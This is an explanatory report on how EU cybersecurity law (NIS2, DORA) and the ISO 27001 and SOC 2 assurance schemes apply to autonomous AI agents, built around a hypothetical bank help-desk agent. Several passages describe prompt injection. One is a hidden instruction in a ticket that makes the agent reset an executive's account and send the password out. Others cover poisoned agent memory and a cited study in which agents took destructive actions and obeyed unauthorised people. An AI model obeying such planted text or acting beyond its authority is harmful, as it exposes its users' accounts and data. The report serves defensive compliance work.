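# How existing cybersecurity regulation applies to autonomous AI agents

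## What AI agents do, and what the four frameworks are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using outside tools, without a person approving every step. Companies use agents in customer service, recruitment, software development and accounting, where they log in to the same systems as staff and change the same records. Those systems already fall under cybersecurity rules. For a company in the European Union, the rules that come up most often are two EU laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and two voluntary schemes that customers expect suppliers to follow, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the American audit report SOC 2.

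None of the four frameworks defines an AI agent, and lawyers, auditors and security specialists disagree about how much that matters. A rule on access to a bank's records can apply to software it doesn't mention. But a rule can also assume without saying so, for instance, that whoever uses an account is a person who can explain afterwards why they used it.

### What makes a system an agent

The EU's AI Act does not define the term either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) attributes this to a deliberate choice: the legislature defined "AI system" by what such a system does, so that it would not have to revise the definition with every new design. The paper lists five traits that set agents apart. An agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and orders them. It uses external software such as databases, browsers and email. It carries out intermediate steps without approval for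 each one. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending a message or moving money. It adjusts its plan based on the results, which can mean trying again, taking another approach or handing the matter to a person.

Handling a forgotten password illustrates how agents differ from chatbots and fixed scripts. A chatbot explains how to reset the password, and the user decides whether to do it. A fixed script always sends a reset link to the registered address, so a reviewer can read the code and know every action it will take. An agent might receive a message from someone whose phone broke, who has no access to the registered address and who needs a payroll file by noon. It looks up the account, finds that the login codes still go to the old phone, and then resets the account, asks for more proof or calls a colleague. Nobody specified those steps in advance. An agent has neither a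 person deciding whether to carry out each action nor code that fixes its actions in advance, unless somebody builds in such a safeguard.

Nannini and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from systems that need confirmation for every action to systems that complete long chains of steps alone. They also argue that the laws that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent's design is, in their view, a poor guide to which laws apply, since most agents share the same basic construction.

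### A support agent inside a bank

In a hypothetical case, a managed service provider (a company that runs other firms' IT) has its headquarters in an EU country and a bank as a customer. The provider runs an AI support agent inside the bank's systems. The agent reads the tickets that bank staff submit when something does not work, looks up records, resets accounts and keeps notes from earlier tickets.

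The language model in this agent can only produce text. To let it act, the provider's engineers give it a list of tools that describes each one and the details it needs. When a ticket seems to require an account reset, the model writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, containing the tool's name and the employee's user number. Ordinary software carries out the request in the bank's system and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to produce its next step. Security engineers call the login that performs the reset a non-human identity, because it belongs to software and not to a person. Any dependable check on whether the reset is allowed has to be in the surrounding software, because a model that usually declines improper requests will not decline all of them.

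Agent memory is information an agent stores in one task and uses in later ones. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the surrounding software saves the agent's notes in a file or database and gives the model the relevant ones when a new ticket arrives. If the agent noted in March that the treasury team wants its shared mailbox unlocked without a callback, that note can change how it handles a ticket in June, even though nobody has changed the software in between.

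The agent also acts with authority that a person or another agent has delegated to it. When a branch manager asks it to reopen an account, it acts on that manager's authority. It may hand part of the job to another agent, perhaps one that only checks identities, and the authority is then one step further from the manager. In some set-ups the agent uses the manager's login, so the bank's log shows the manager's name. In others it has its own login, and the log may show the agent but not who made the request.

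Prompt injection makes AI agents a security problem as well as a reliability problem. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. A ticket to the support agent could include a line, perhaps in white type on a white background, telling it to reset the finance director's account and send the temporary password to an outside address. The attacker needs no stolen password or malware. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the agent acts against its user's intentions while using its own legitimate permissions. It adds that companies routinely give agents far wider access than any single task requires. It also cites a study in which agents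 with command-line access, email and lasting memory carried out destructive actions and obeyed people who had no authority over them. The study shows that such failures happen, but not how often they would happen in a well-defended system.

### NIS2: a directive that works through national law

The provider's own legal duties come from NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555. An EU directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the provider obeys a Dutch or an Irish statute, for example, rather than the directive itself. NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 critical sectors, and some smaller ones. The European Commission's *Commission calls 23 Member States fully transpose NIS2 Directive* lists sectors including health, energy, transport, public administration and "ICT service management", which covers managed service providers. Organisations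 in scope must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, and their management body (the board or its equivalent) is responsible for the risk measures.

National authorities check compliance more closely for some classes of organisation than for others. A managed service provider with 250 or more staff is an "essential entity", which the authority may inspect without any sign of a breach. A medium-sized one is normally an "important entity", and the authority acts only when it has evidence or some indication of a breach.

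Under Article 34 of the directive, national law must set a maximum fine for breaches of the risk-management or reporting duties. For essential entities, that maximum must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million or 1.4%. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A country can set a higher maximum, and an authority can impose a much smaller fine in a given case. As a last resort, an authority can also seek to have an essential entity's chief executive temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions.

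All of this depends on a national law being in place, and several countries passed theirs late or have not yet done so. Member states had until 17 October 2024. On 28 November 2024 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 23 of the 27 governments, according to CDE Almería, a university documentation centre on EU affairs. On 7 May 2025 it sent 19 governments reasoned opinions, the last formal warning before court (Brussels Signal, *EU takes France and Spain to court over cybersecurity law delay*, 2026). By early July 2026 it had referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice (Law Society of Ireland, *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill*, 2026). The Commission wants the court to impose on each country a lump sum and daily penalties until it complies, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*.

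The four countries have since moved at different speeds. The Dutch law, the Cyberbeveiligingswet, has applied since 15 August 2026, according to Gemeente.nu's *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht* (2026). In France, the National Assembly passed its bill on 17 November by 464 votes to 64, but deputies and senators still have to agree on a common text. The bill would raise the number of French organisations with strengthened duties from about 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, according to *Cybersécurité* (2026) by LCP, the French parliamentary channel. Ireland's government published its bill only at the start of December, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026), and plans to divide supervision among twelve sector authorities led by the National Cyber Security Centre. Spain's cabinet approved a draft in January 2025, but it had gone no further by mid-2026,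 according to Brussels Signal.

This matters for the support agent because a managed service provider answers to the country where it has its main establishment, wherever its customers are. Under the Court of Justice's settled case law, a state cannot enforce a directive against a private company before it has written the directive into national law. A provider based in Amsterdam therefore already faces the NIS2 regime for what its agent does in the bank, while a provider based in Dublin that runs an identical agent does not yet face the fines. The security requirements differ less than their enforcement, because a Commission implementing regulation of October 2024 sets out the detailed measures for managed service providers. CDE Almería notes that on 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments intended to make the directive clearer.

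### DORA: one regulation for finance

DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to the bank since 17 January 2025. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement it. It binds twenty kinds of financial entity, from banks and insurers to crypto-asset service providers. Banking is also a NIS2 sector, but DORA takes precedence for financial entities where the two laws overlap on risk management and incident reporting. DORA requires the bank to keep its technology secure and working, test it, report major incidents and control the risks from its suppliers.

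DORA covers a financial firm's information and communication technology in general, with stricter requirements for systems that support a critical or important function. An agent that resets staff accounts is therefore covered, even if it has nothing to do with loans. Mishcon de Reya's checklist describes this scope too narrowly when it links DORA to agents that a financial firm uses "for credit or trading".

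DORA affects the provider mainly through the bank. The provider is a third-party provider, an outside company that supplies technology services to a regulated firm. The bank may use it only under a written contract, which must, among other terms, require the provider to help when an incident occurs and, for critical or important functions, to let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit it. The bank remains fully responsible to its supervisor for what it has outsourced. Direct EU oversight applies only to a small group of suppliers that the European supervisory authorities designate as critical to the whole financial sector. Such a supplier can face a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate with that oversight, for at most six months. An ordinary managed service provider is unlikely to be in that group. If its agent fails, it faces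 a claim from the bank or the loss of the contract.

The bank answers to its national financial supervisor, or to the European Central Bank if it is among the largest. Unlike NIS2, DORA sets no floors for fines on financial entities. It requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties but lets them choose the amounts, so the penalty for the same failure can differ between countries even though the duties are identical.

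### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2: assurance for customers

No law requires the provider in this example to hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Its customers in effect do, because a bank that must control its suppliers wants independent evidence. Once the bank writes either one into the contract, the provider has a binding duty to the bank, though not to the state.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It describes a management system for information security, in which an organisation repeatedly identifies its risks, chooses controls (measures such as access checks or logs) to reduce them, checks whether the controls work and corrects what does not. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, and the organisation must compare its choices with that list and justify whatever it leaves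 out. An independent certification body then audits the system. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller yearly audits in between.

A certificate covers only what the organisation has put in scope. If the provider certified its data centre and a separate product team later started running the support agent, the certificate may not cover the agent, and a customer has to read the scope statement to find out. When auditors find a serious failing, the provider has to correct it. If the provider does not, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate but cannot impose a fine.

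SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, measured against the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Sales material often wrongly treats it as a certificate. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and describes the accountants' tests and any exceptions they found.

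An accountant who finds serious problems in a SOC 2 examination issues a qualified or adverse opinion, and customers draw their own conclusions, since the report has no pass mark. A Type 2 report can give the bank more information than a certificate. It may show, for example, that the accountants sampled forty account resets and found three without approval. The sample may or may not include resets by the agent, depending on how the provider described its system and which controls it listed.

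Neither document determines whether the provider or the bank has met its legal duties. Mishcon de Reya, relying on work by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that no single international standard covers all the EU's legal cybersecurity requirements.

### Three views

If the support agent follows the hidden line in the ticket and resets the finance director's account, the provider may have to answer to its NIS2 authority and the bank to its financial supervisor. The provider's certifier and accountants may also ask about the case at their next visit. There are three broad views on whether the existing rules are adequate for that situation.

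Some lawyers and practitioners think the existing frameworks are sufficient for AI agents because they are technology-neutral. They set out duties and results without naming a technology, and so already apply to an agent as they do to any other system or supplier. Others accept the frameworks as a foundation but think their general controls leave too much unspecified, and want organisations to add controls for agents that cover areas such as tool permissions, memory and delegation. Still others argue that the laws must change, because they presuppose stable products, fixed roles and a responsible human behind each action, and added controls cannot create a legal duty that the text does not contain.

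## The view that NIS2 and DORA already cover AI agents

The argument that the two EU laws are sufficient starts from the definition of "network and information systems", which NIS2 protects. Article 6 of the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) defines the term broadly. It covers electronic communications networks, any device or group of connected devices that "pursuant to a programme, carry out automatic processing of digital data", and the digital data that those networks and devices store, process, retrieve or transmit for their operation, use, protection and maintenance. Article 3 of DORA, the European Union regulation for finance, adopts the NIS2 definition, so an agent that falls within the term in one law also falls within it in the other.

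The support agent fits the definition easily. It is software on servers, owned by the provider or a cloud company, that process tickets and tool calls automatically. Its language model is a large file of numbers that the servers load and calculate with, so it is digital data, as are the notes the agent keeps from earlier tickets. The processing also happens under a "programme", because the code that runs the model and carries out its tool calls is ordinary software. That is the only word that could cause trouble, since the agent, unlike a fixed script, might answer the same ticket with a reset on Monday and a request for more proof on Tuesday, but the definition doesn't require predictable output.

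The definitions of security and risk are just as broad. Under NIS2, the security of a system is its ability to resist any event that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The cause of the event does not matter. If the finance director's temporary password reaches a stranger, the bank has lost the confidentiality of that data, whether a thief stole a login, an engineer made a mistake or the agent followed a line of white text in a ticket. DORA defines an information and communication technology (ICT) risk as "any reasonably identifiable circumstance" in the use of such systems that could compromise their security. Security researchers have written about prompt injection for years, so a bank would struggle to argue that the risk was not reasonably identifiable.

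Both laws also leave room for new technology. NIS2 requires measures that take account of the state of the art, so the protection an agent needs rises as the field learns more, without any amendment. DORA's Article 13 requires all but the smallest financial firms to monitor new technology continuously and to understand how its use could affect their security. People who hold this view see such general wording as a strength, because a list of technologies drawn up in December 2022, when the EU adopted both laws, would not have included AI agents.

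### The ten measures in NIS2 Article 21

Article 21(1) requires organisations in scope to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems they use for their operations or services. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on the organisation's size and exposure, and on how likely and severe incidents would be. An agent that drafts replies for a technician therefore needs less protection than one that resets accounts inside a bank. Article 21(2) lists ten kinds of measure that every such organisation must have as a minimum. The table applies each to the provider's support agent. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because the directive gives no examples.

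| Article 21(2) | What it could mean for the support agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Risk analysis and information system security policies | The risk analysis names the agent, its tools and the ways an attacker could misuse them |
| (b) Incident handling | Staff can notice a wrongful reset, stop the agent and reverse what it did |
| (c) Business continuity, backups and crisis management | The help desk can still reset accounts when the agent or its model is unavailable |
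| (d) Supply chain security | The provider assesses the company that supplies the model |
| (e) Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems, including handling vulnerabilities | The provider tests the agent before release and acts on weaknesses that outsiders report |
| (f) Procedures to assess whether the measures work | The provider regularly sends the agent test tickets that contain hidden instructions |
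| (g) Basic cyber hygiene and training | Staff learn that text in a ticket can steer the agent |
| (h) Cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | The provider encrypts the agent's login keys and stored notes |
| (i) Human resources security, access control and asset management | The agent appears in the inventory and has only the permissions its job needs |
| (j) Multi-factor or continuous authentication and secured communications, where appropriate | People who configure the agent need more than a password to log in |

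Most of NIS2's list of security measures carries over to agents easily, but a few items are clearly written for people. Human resources security usually means background checks, terms of employment and steps for when somebody leaves. An agent has no employment record, so the provider has to work out an equivalent. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. An agent logs in with a stored key, and a second key stored beside the first adds little security.

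Defenders of the existing text reply that the list is a minimum, and that the general duty in Article 21(1) applies to whatever the list leaves out. A provider that skips multi-factor authentication for its agent because the method does not suit software must still protect the agent's login another way, for instance with keys that expire after a few minutes. Article 21(4) also requires an organisation that finds it falls short to correct the problem without undue delay. If an engineer discovers that the agent holds administrator rights at every customer, the provider cannot wait for the next annual review to fix it.

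The weakness of this argument is that it isn't yet settled what "appropriate" security measures are for agents. A provider must do something about prompt injection, but competent engineers could disagree about what is enough, and NIS2 has no test for resolving the disagreement. It leaves that to standards, national authorities and eventually courts.

### What NIS2 requires of the board

Article 20 requires member states to ensure that an organisation's management body approves the measures it takes under Article 21 and oversees their implementation. Member states must also make it possible to hold the management body liable when the organisation infringes Article 21. Members of the management body must take training that gives them enough knowledge to identify risks and assess how the organisation manages them.

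The provider's directors therefore cannot treat the support agent as a purely technical matter. If they approve a security programme that never mentions software able to reset accounts at a bank, and the authority later finds that the programme breached Article 21, they may be personally liable in whatever form national law provides. A director who pleads ignorance of how agents work would also have to explain how they met their training duty.

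The liability arises only when the organisation's measures fall short of Article 21. A single bad reset does not prove that they did, since a well-run provider can still suffer an incident. Article 20 also does not require the board to approve individual systems, so directors might approve a sound general policy and never learn that a product team had connected an agent to a customer's systems. Critics could fairly call that a gap, although directors who oversee implementation ought to know about systems with such wide access.

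Article 20 of NIS2 does not mention artificial intelligence, and as of early December 2026 no authority appears to have published an interpretation that applies it to AI agents. The claim that NIS2 makes directors answerable for agents is therefore an inference from the text, though a short one, because directors answer for the cybersecurity measures and those measures must cover the systems in use.

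### What Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds

Some organisations have much more detailed rules. Article 21(5) of NIS2 required the Commission to write technical requirements for a list of mostly digital businesses, including cloud and data centre companies, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and trust service providers (companies that issue electronic signatures and similar proofs). The resulting Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 covers the provider in the example. The Commission could have extended such rules to other sectors but did not do so here, so a hospital or water company that runs an identical agent for its own staff has only Article 21 and its national law to work with.

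The regulation's annex turns the ten measures into requirements under thirteen headings, such as incident handling, supply chain security, access control and asset management. The strongest textual support for the view is in the access control section, which requires the access policy to cover access by network and information systems as well as by persons. The rule therefore explicitly covers software that logs in to other software. The organisation must grant access rights according to need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties, and keep a register of the rights granted. It must also limit the scope and duration of access for outsiders such as suppliers.

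The support agent would have its own entry in the provider's register, which might allow it to reset ordinary staff accounts but not those of administrators or the finance director. The annex also requires monitoring and logging, and it requires supplier contracts to set security terms that extend to subcontractors. Many of its requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible". A company that relies on such a phrase to leave something out must record its reasons in a form others can understand, so the provider could not leave out its agent without explanation. The annex's rules on identity and on changes to systems are harder to apply to an agent.

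NIS2 sets minimum requirements, and Article 5 lets member states demand a higher level of security. A government worried about AI agents in hospitals could add rules for those agents without waiting for new EU legislation.

### DORA's risk-management duties for the bank

The bank follows DORA for its own risk management. Article 3 defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the systems that a financial firm uses, so the support agent counts as one of the bank's assets even though the provider built and owns it. Articles 5 to 15 set out what the bank must do about its assets, starting with the board's duties and going from finding risks to recovering from failures.

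Article 5 of DORA places stricter duties on the board than NIS2 does. The management body must define, approve and oversee the arrangements for managing ICT risk, and it bears "the ultimate responsibility" for that risk. It must also approve the policy on outside technology suppliers and set up reporting channels through which it learns of supplier arrangements and planned material changes to them. Article 6 requires a documented risk-management framework, which the bank must review at least once a year and after every major incident. Larger firms must also assign oversight of ICT risk to a control function independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest, so a team that wants an AI agent to shorten help-desk queues should not also decide whether the agent is safe.

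Article 7 of DORA requires systems to be reliable and to have enough capacity, including when the firm introduces new technology. Article 8 requires the bank to identify its assets and map how they are configured and how they depend on one another. For the agent, this mapping is perhaps the most useful exercise in the regulation. The agent's list of tools shows which systems it can reach. The bank might find that the agent can both unlock a mailbox and change the phone number that receives login codes, which together are enough to take over an account. All but the very smallest firms must also assess risks at each major change, and before and after they connect new technology to a legacy system.

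The rules in Article 9 of DORA bear most directly on what the agent can do. The bank must limit access to what "legitimate and approved functions and activities" require. The text does not specify whose access it means, and those who think DORA already covers agents read it to include software. The bank must design its network connections so that it can cut or segment them instantly, which in effect requires it to be able to disconnect the agent from its own side. Article 9 also has a rule on changes to systems, which fits the agent's code better than its memory.

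The next articles deal with failure. Article 10 requires the bank to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with thresholds that trigger an alert. One obvious pattern to watch for would be a reset of a senior executive's account followed within seconds by an email to an outside address. Article 11 requires plans to contain incidents and keep important functions running. Article 12 requires backups and tested ways to restore data, which would include the agent's notes if an attacker had planted false ones. Article 13 requires security training for all employees and a review after any major incident that disrupts the bank's core activities. Article 14 covers communication with clients and the public during a crisis.

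Under Article 15, the EU's financial supervisory authorities drafted more detailed standards, which the Commission adopted as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774. The regulation covers logging, encryption, access rights and tests of new systems, among other matters. It requires firms to check the source code of their applications for anomalies before using them. That check would find a flaw in the software around the agent, but it would reveal little about how the language model responds to a cleverly written ticket, because that behaviour is not written in the code. The regulation also requires firms to test whether a new system suits its intended purpose, which the bank can do by trying the agent on difficult tickets. As elsewhere in DORA, the bank can choose how to meet the requirements that apply to the agent.

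### From the bank to the provider to the model developer

The agent depends on companies the bank may never have dealt with. The bank has a contract with the managed service provider, which rents a language model from the model's developer or from a cloud company that hosts it. A change or failure at the developer or the cloud company can alter what happens in the bank's accounts.

Article 28 of DORA leaves responsibility with the bank. Before signing a technology contract, the bank must assess the risks, check that the supplier is suitable and decide whether the service supports a "critical or important function", which means one whose failure would materially damage the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. It must also keep a register of all its technology contracts. Article 30 requires each contract to include at least a clear description of the service, the places where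 the supplier processes data and help during incidents, along with other minimum terms.

DORA's strongest duties apply only when the supplier supports a critical or important function. Article 30 then requires rights of inspection and audit, performance targets, and notice of developments that could materially affect the service. Article 28 requires a tested plan for leaving the supplier. Article 29 requires the bank to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service.

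Much therefore depends on how the bank classifies the support agent. Password help for branch staff may not look critical, since a day without it would be an inconvenience. But the same agent might be able to reset the accounts of people who release large payments, and a wrongful reset there could be very serious. The definition in Article 3 covers the effects of defective performance as well as disruption. A bank that considers only what happens when the agent is unavailable will classify it too low, and most of DORA's supplier rules will then not apply.

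Where the function is critical or important, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532 governs subcontracting. Before allowing subcontractors, the bank must check that the provider can choose and assess them properly, and that the bank and its supervisor will have rights of access and audit over them. The provider must announce material changes to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess them and object, and the bank can end the contract if the provider makes them despite an objection. On this reading, a provider would have to tell the bank before moving its agent to another company's model. It is less clear that the rule would apply when a developer updates its own model under the same name, since the subcontractor would be the same.

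The supervisory authorities' draft of the subcontracting standard included an article on monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors. The Commission rejected that article in early 2025 because it went beyond the powers DORA gave the authorities. The bank still has to judge whether a long chain is too hard to monitor, but the standard does not require it to monitor every link itself.

NIS2 places duties on the provider in the same chain. Article 21(2)(d) requires the provider to manage security in its relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers", and Article 21(3) requires it to consider each one's specific vulnerabilities and secure development procedures. If the provider buys the model from its developer, it must examine the developer. If it buys access through a cloud company, the cloud company is the direct supplier, and the explicit supplier duty covers the developer only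 indirectly, even though the model and the risk are the same. The provider's general duty to manage risk still applies.

An AI model's developer may have few duties under either law. NIS2 does not list building AI models among the activities it covers, although a developer that also runs a cloud service could be in scope. DORA's direct oversight would apply to the developer only if the European Supervisory Authorities (the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets) designated it as critical under Article 31. They consider how badly a supplier's failure would affect the financial system, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A model that a bank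 uses through one of these large clouds is therefore closer to direct EU oversight than the same model bought from its developer.

Legal rights are also less useful to banks with little bargaining power. The Bankenverband (2026), the association of Germany's private banks, published a factsheet on a June webinar about the cyber risks of the most capable AI models. The association warned that banks could become even more dependent on individual suppliers outside the EU because only a few companies supply these models. A right to inspect a subcontractor is worth less to a small bank when the subcontractor is one of a few companies that everybody needs.

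### BaFin's guidance on AI under DORA

The most detailed official support for this view is *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (December 2025), 38 pages of guidance from BaFin, the German financial supervisor, on the ICT risks of using AI in financial firms. BaFin drew partly on conversations with firms, and it writes that the document is neither a binding interpretation of DORA nor a statement of supervisory expectations. A bank therefore cannot breach the guidance, and following it does not guarantee compliance with DORA.

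BaFin also argues from definitions. It starts with the AI Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying degrees of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It classifies such systems as network and information systems under DORA. It treats an AI system as a combination of ICT assets and infrastructure, and the model inside it as a software asset. BaFin concludes that firms should include AI systems in their existing risk-management framework.

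BaFin concludes that DORA contains sufficient requirements for an effective framework to manage the risks of AI systems. No other supervisor has come closer to endorsing the view that NIS2 and DORA already cover AI agents. The conclusion depends, however, on BaFin's decision to adopt the AI Act's definition of an AI system without considering the parts about autonomy and adaptiveness, the model's mathematical method or the data behind it. Those exclusions make sense in a document about ICT risk. But autonomy and adaptiveness set agents apart, so the conclusion does not account for what is new about them.

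Much of the practical advice would still help a bank with an agent. BaFin recommends that firms keep complete logs of AI decisions and model versions where the risk justifies it, and set thresholds that indicate misbehaviour in systems that support critical functions. It suggests that firms flag incidents involving AI in their records, and it applies the same rules to machine-written code as to human-written code. BaFin also points out that an ordinary application can become an AI system when somebody connects it to an outside model, and that tests should look for such connections. It describes unannounced changes to third-party models as a particular difficulty for testing, a problem the provider in the example would face with every update from the developer.

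BaFin also says that where AI supports a critical or important function, a firm should know at all times which subcontractors help process its data, and where. Audit rights should cover all subcontractors, so that an examiner can see the relevant AI logs. Before signing a contract, firms should decide how they could move models and data to another supplier. To reduce dependence on a model's operator, BaFin suggests, among other remedies, using several models from different companies, though it acknowledges that this costs more to run and maintain.

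The guidance ends with a case study of a financial firm that introduces an assistant based on a large language model to help employees write texts, emails and presentations. BaFin compares running it on the firm's own hardware, in the firm's own section of a cloud, and in a cloud outside that section. The main concerns are leaks of confidential data, manipulated training data and unauthorised access. An employee reads what the assistant writes and decides whether to send it.

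Some of the case study applies to more than drafting. BaFin describes prompt injection, including through instructions hidden in a web page, and warns that attackers could use the model's interfaces to get into connected systems. The possible safeguards it names are suitable access rights, isolating the model, limiting the use of language models in systems that support critical functions, and mandatory human review of security-critical answers and recommendations. It also suggests that a person, such as the data owner, approve connections to other company systems. These measures are all sensible for the support agent, but the human checks work by taking away its autonomy, since an agent that needs a person to approve every reset can only prepare resets.

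The published text of BaFin's guidance does not use the word "agent" or "agentic", although some software vendors describe it as naming agentic workflows. Among the uses of AI listed in its introduction, the closest to an agent is software that helps insurers pay small claims automatically, and the guidance does not discuss it further. BaFin says it may adapt the guidance to technical progress, so a later version could cover agents.

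A new German law implementing the AI Act has since extended BaFin's authority to monitor AI in banks and insurers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bafin überwacht KI-Einsatz in Banken und Versicherungen* (2026). BaFin's new task concentrates on systems that firms use directly for regulated financial services, so a help-desk agent that resets passwords would probably fall outside it and still be covered by DORA.

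### What EU financial supervisors wrote in 2026

The European Supervisory Authorities' joint statement *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (31 July 2026) seems at first sight to settle the question for finance. It describes DORA and the AI Act as "a solid foundation" for tackling the risks from the release of highly capable AI models, and calls the framework technology-neutral. It asks for no new legislation and encourages firms to act faster within the existing rules.

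The authorities, however, are mostly concerned with risks from outside the firm. The statement opens with AI tools that quickly find and exploit weaknesses in software, including in infrastructure that many firms share. Its annex lists 16 strategies, such as automatic patching, continuous scanning and closer monitoring of suppliers, along with the risk each one addresses. Every one of those risks is an attacker who uses AI or an attack that AI makes faster or more complex. The annex imposes no additional requirements, and the authorities present its entries as illustrations.

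Very little in the eight pages concerns AI that a firm runs itself. The authorities want firms to include AI and machine-learning components in their inventories of IT assets, and to update their limits on the risks they will accept to reflect both "the internal use of such models" and indirect exposure to them. Neither passage explains what a firm should do about a model that holds permissions and acts on them. The annex does recommend that firms give each user the least access necessary and, as their controls mature, grant access only while someone needs it. Both measures would limit the damage from a manipulated support agent, although the authorities recommend them as a defence against intruders.

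The authorities present their statement alongside a warning of 25 June 2026 from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. The warning concerns systemic cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. According to the ESAs' summary, misuse of these models could have a substantial impact, and disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit many institutions at once. The European Central Bank also wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises about AI-enabled threats, telling them to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had already found. This letter, too, is about attackers using AI. A bank that repairs an old flaw in its access controls will also be safer when it uses an agent, but only as a side effect.

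The ESAs have also questioned the designated critical suppliers about how they manage the new risks. They have begun to include AI-related risks in their method for examining those suppliers, and plan more work for 2027. These examinations may eventually produce the first official findings on how large cloud companies control the models they host, but the ESAs have not yet published any results on agents.

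The July statement still gives the first view some support. Three authorities with the power to propose detailed rules considered a rapid advance in AI and chose to rely on the existing framework. But they were considering attackers, and DORA was written with attackers in mind, so the statement is weaker evidence about software that the bank itself has authorised to act.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in its September monthly report. The article examines payments that AI agents plan, start or steer on their own. At the low end of autonomy, the user sets the amount and means of payment, and the agent only triggers the transaction. At the high end, the agent chooses the means, time and route, and pays within a mandate without asking again. The Bundesbank expects such mandates to contain limits, for instance on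 the amount, much like a customer's authorisation of a direct debit. It says agentic payments still have a small market share and are mostly at an early stage.

The Bundesbank is concerned that agents make probabilistic decisions, which people cannot always predict or reproduce, while payments depend on people being able to trace what happened. It considers clear "(regulatory)" rules for handling such decisions necessary, among other things, and the brackets leave open how far those rules should be law. The article is not binding, and it is about payments, so it has no direct bearing on help desks. However, the Bundesbank shares the supervision of German banks with BaFin, and technology-neutral wording does not supply the rules for probabilistic decisions that it calls for.

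DORA's Article 7 requires a bank's systems to be reliable but gives no measure of reliability. The support agent might handle 998 of 1,000 tickets correctly and reset the wrong account in the other two. The bank has to decide whether that is good enough, and no supervisor appears to have published a figure or method that would help.

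## The view that ISO 27001 and SOC 2 already cover AI agents

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to decide in advance which risks it will accept, assess its own risks against those criteria and keep a record of the process. Like DORA, it gives no figure for how often an AI support agent may reset the wrong account. People who think the standard already covers AI agents rely mainly on its method, which applies to any risk to information, including the risk from software that can reset accounts. The argument for SOC 2 is similar, because SOC 2 also leaves each company to identify its risks and choose its controls.

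### How the ISO method picks up a new risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2023), a national edition identical to the international text, sets out how to assess and treat risks in two clauses. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation sets its criteria for accepting risks. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope, names an owner for each risk, and estimates the consequences and the realistic likelihood. Under clause 6.1.3, it determines every control it needs to treat those risks, from any source. It then compares those controls with the standard's own list, Annex A, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one.

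The resulting Statement of Applicability lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether they are in place, and explains why any Annex A controls were left out. The risk owners must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. An organisation that omits any part of the method itself cannot claim conformity.

The standard prescribes no scale, so suppose the provider scores consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and accepts any result up to 6. It gives a wrongful reset of the finance director's account a consequence of 5 and a likelihood of 3. The result of 15 is too high, so the provider stops the agent from resetting senior accounts. The provider then lowers the likelihood score to 1, and the risk owner accepts the new result of 5.

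Clause 8.2 of ISO 27001 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. Connecting an agent to a bank's account system is surely a significant change. If the agent is in scope and the provider's last assessment predates the connection, the provider has breached the standard, even though the text doesn't mention AI.

Rooney states this view most plainly in *Does ISO 27001 cover AI agents?*. Rooney, head of engineering and security at Speakeasy, which sells software for controlling agents, argues that agents are exactly the kind of risk clause 6.1.3 is meant to address, so certified companies need no new framework or second audit. But Rooney also says that employees have connected agents to company systems without going through procurement, and that many companies are discovering they no longer comply. An unnamed security executive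 quoted on the page describes an ISO assessment that found gaps in the company's AI controls, which the company did not have to report that year but would the next. This is one anonymous remark on a vendor's website, so it shows little about how common such gaps are.

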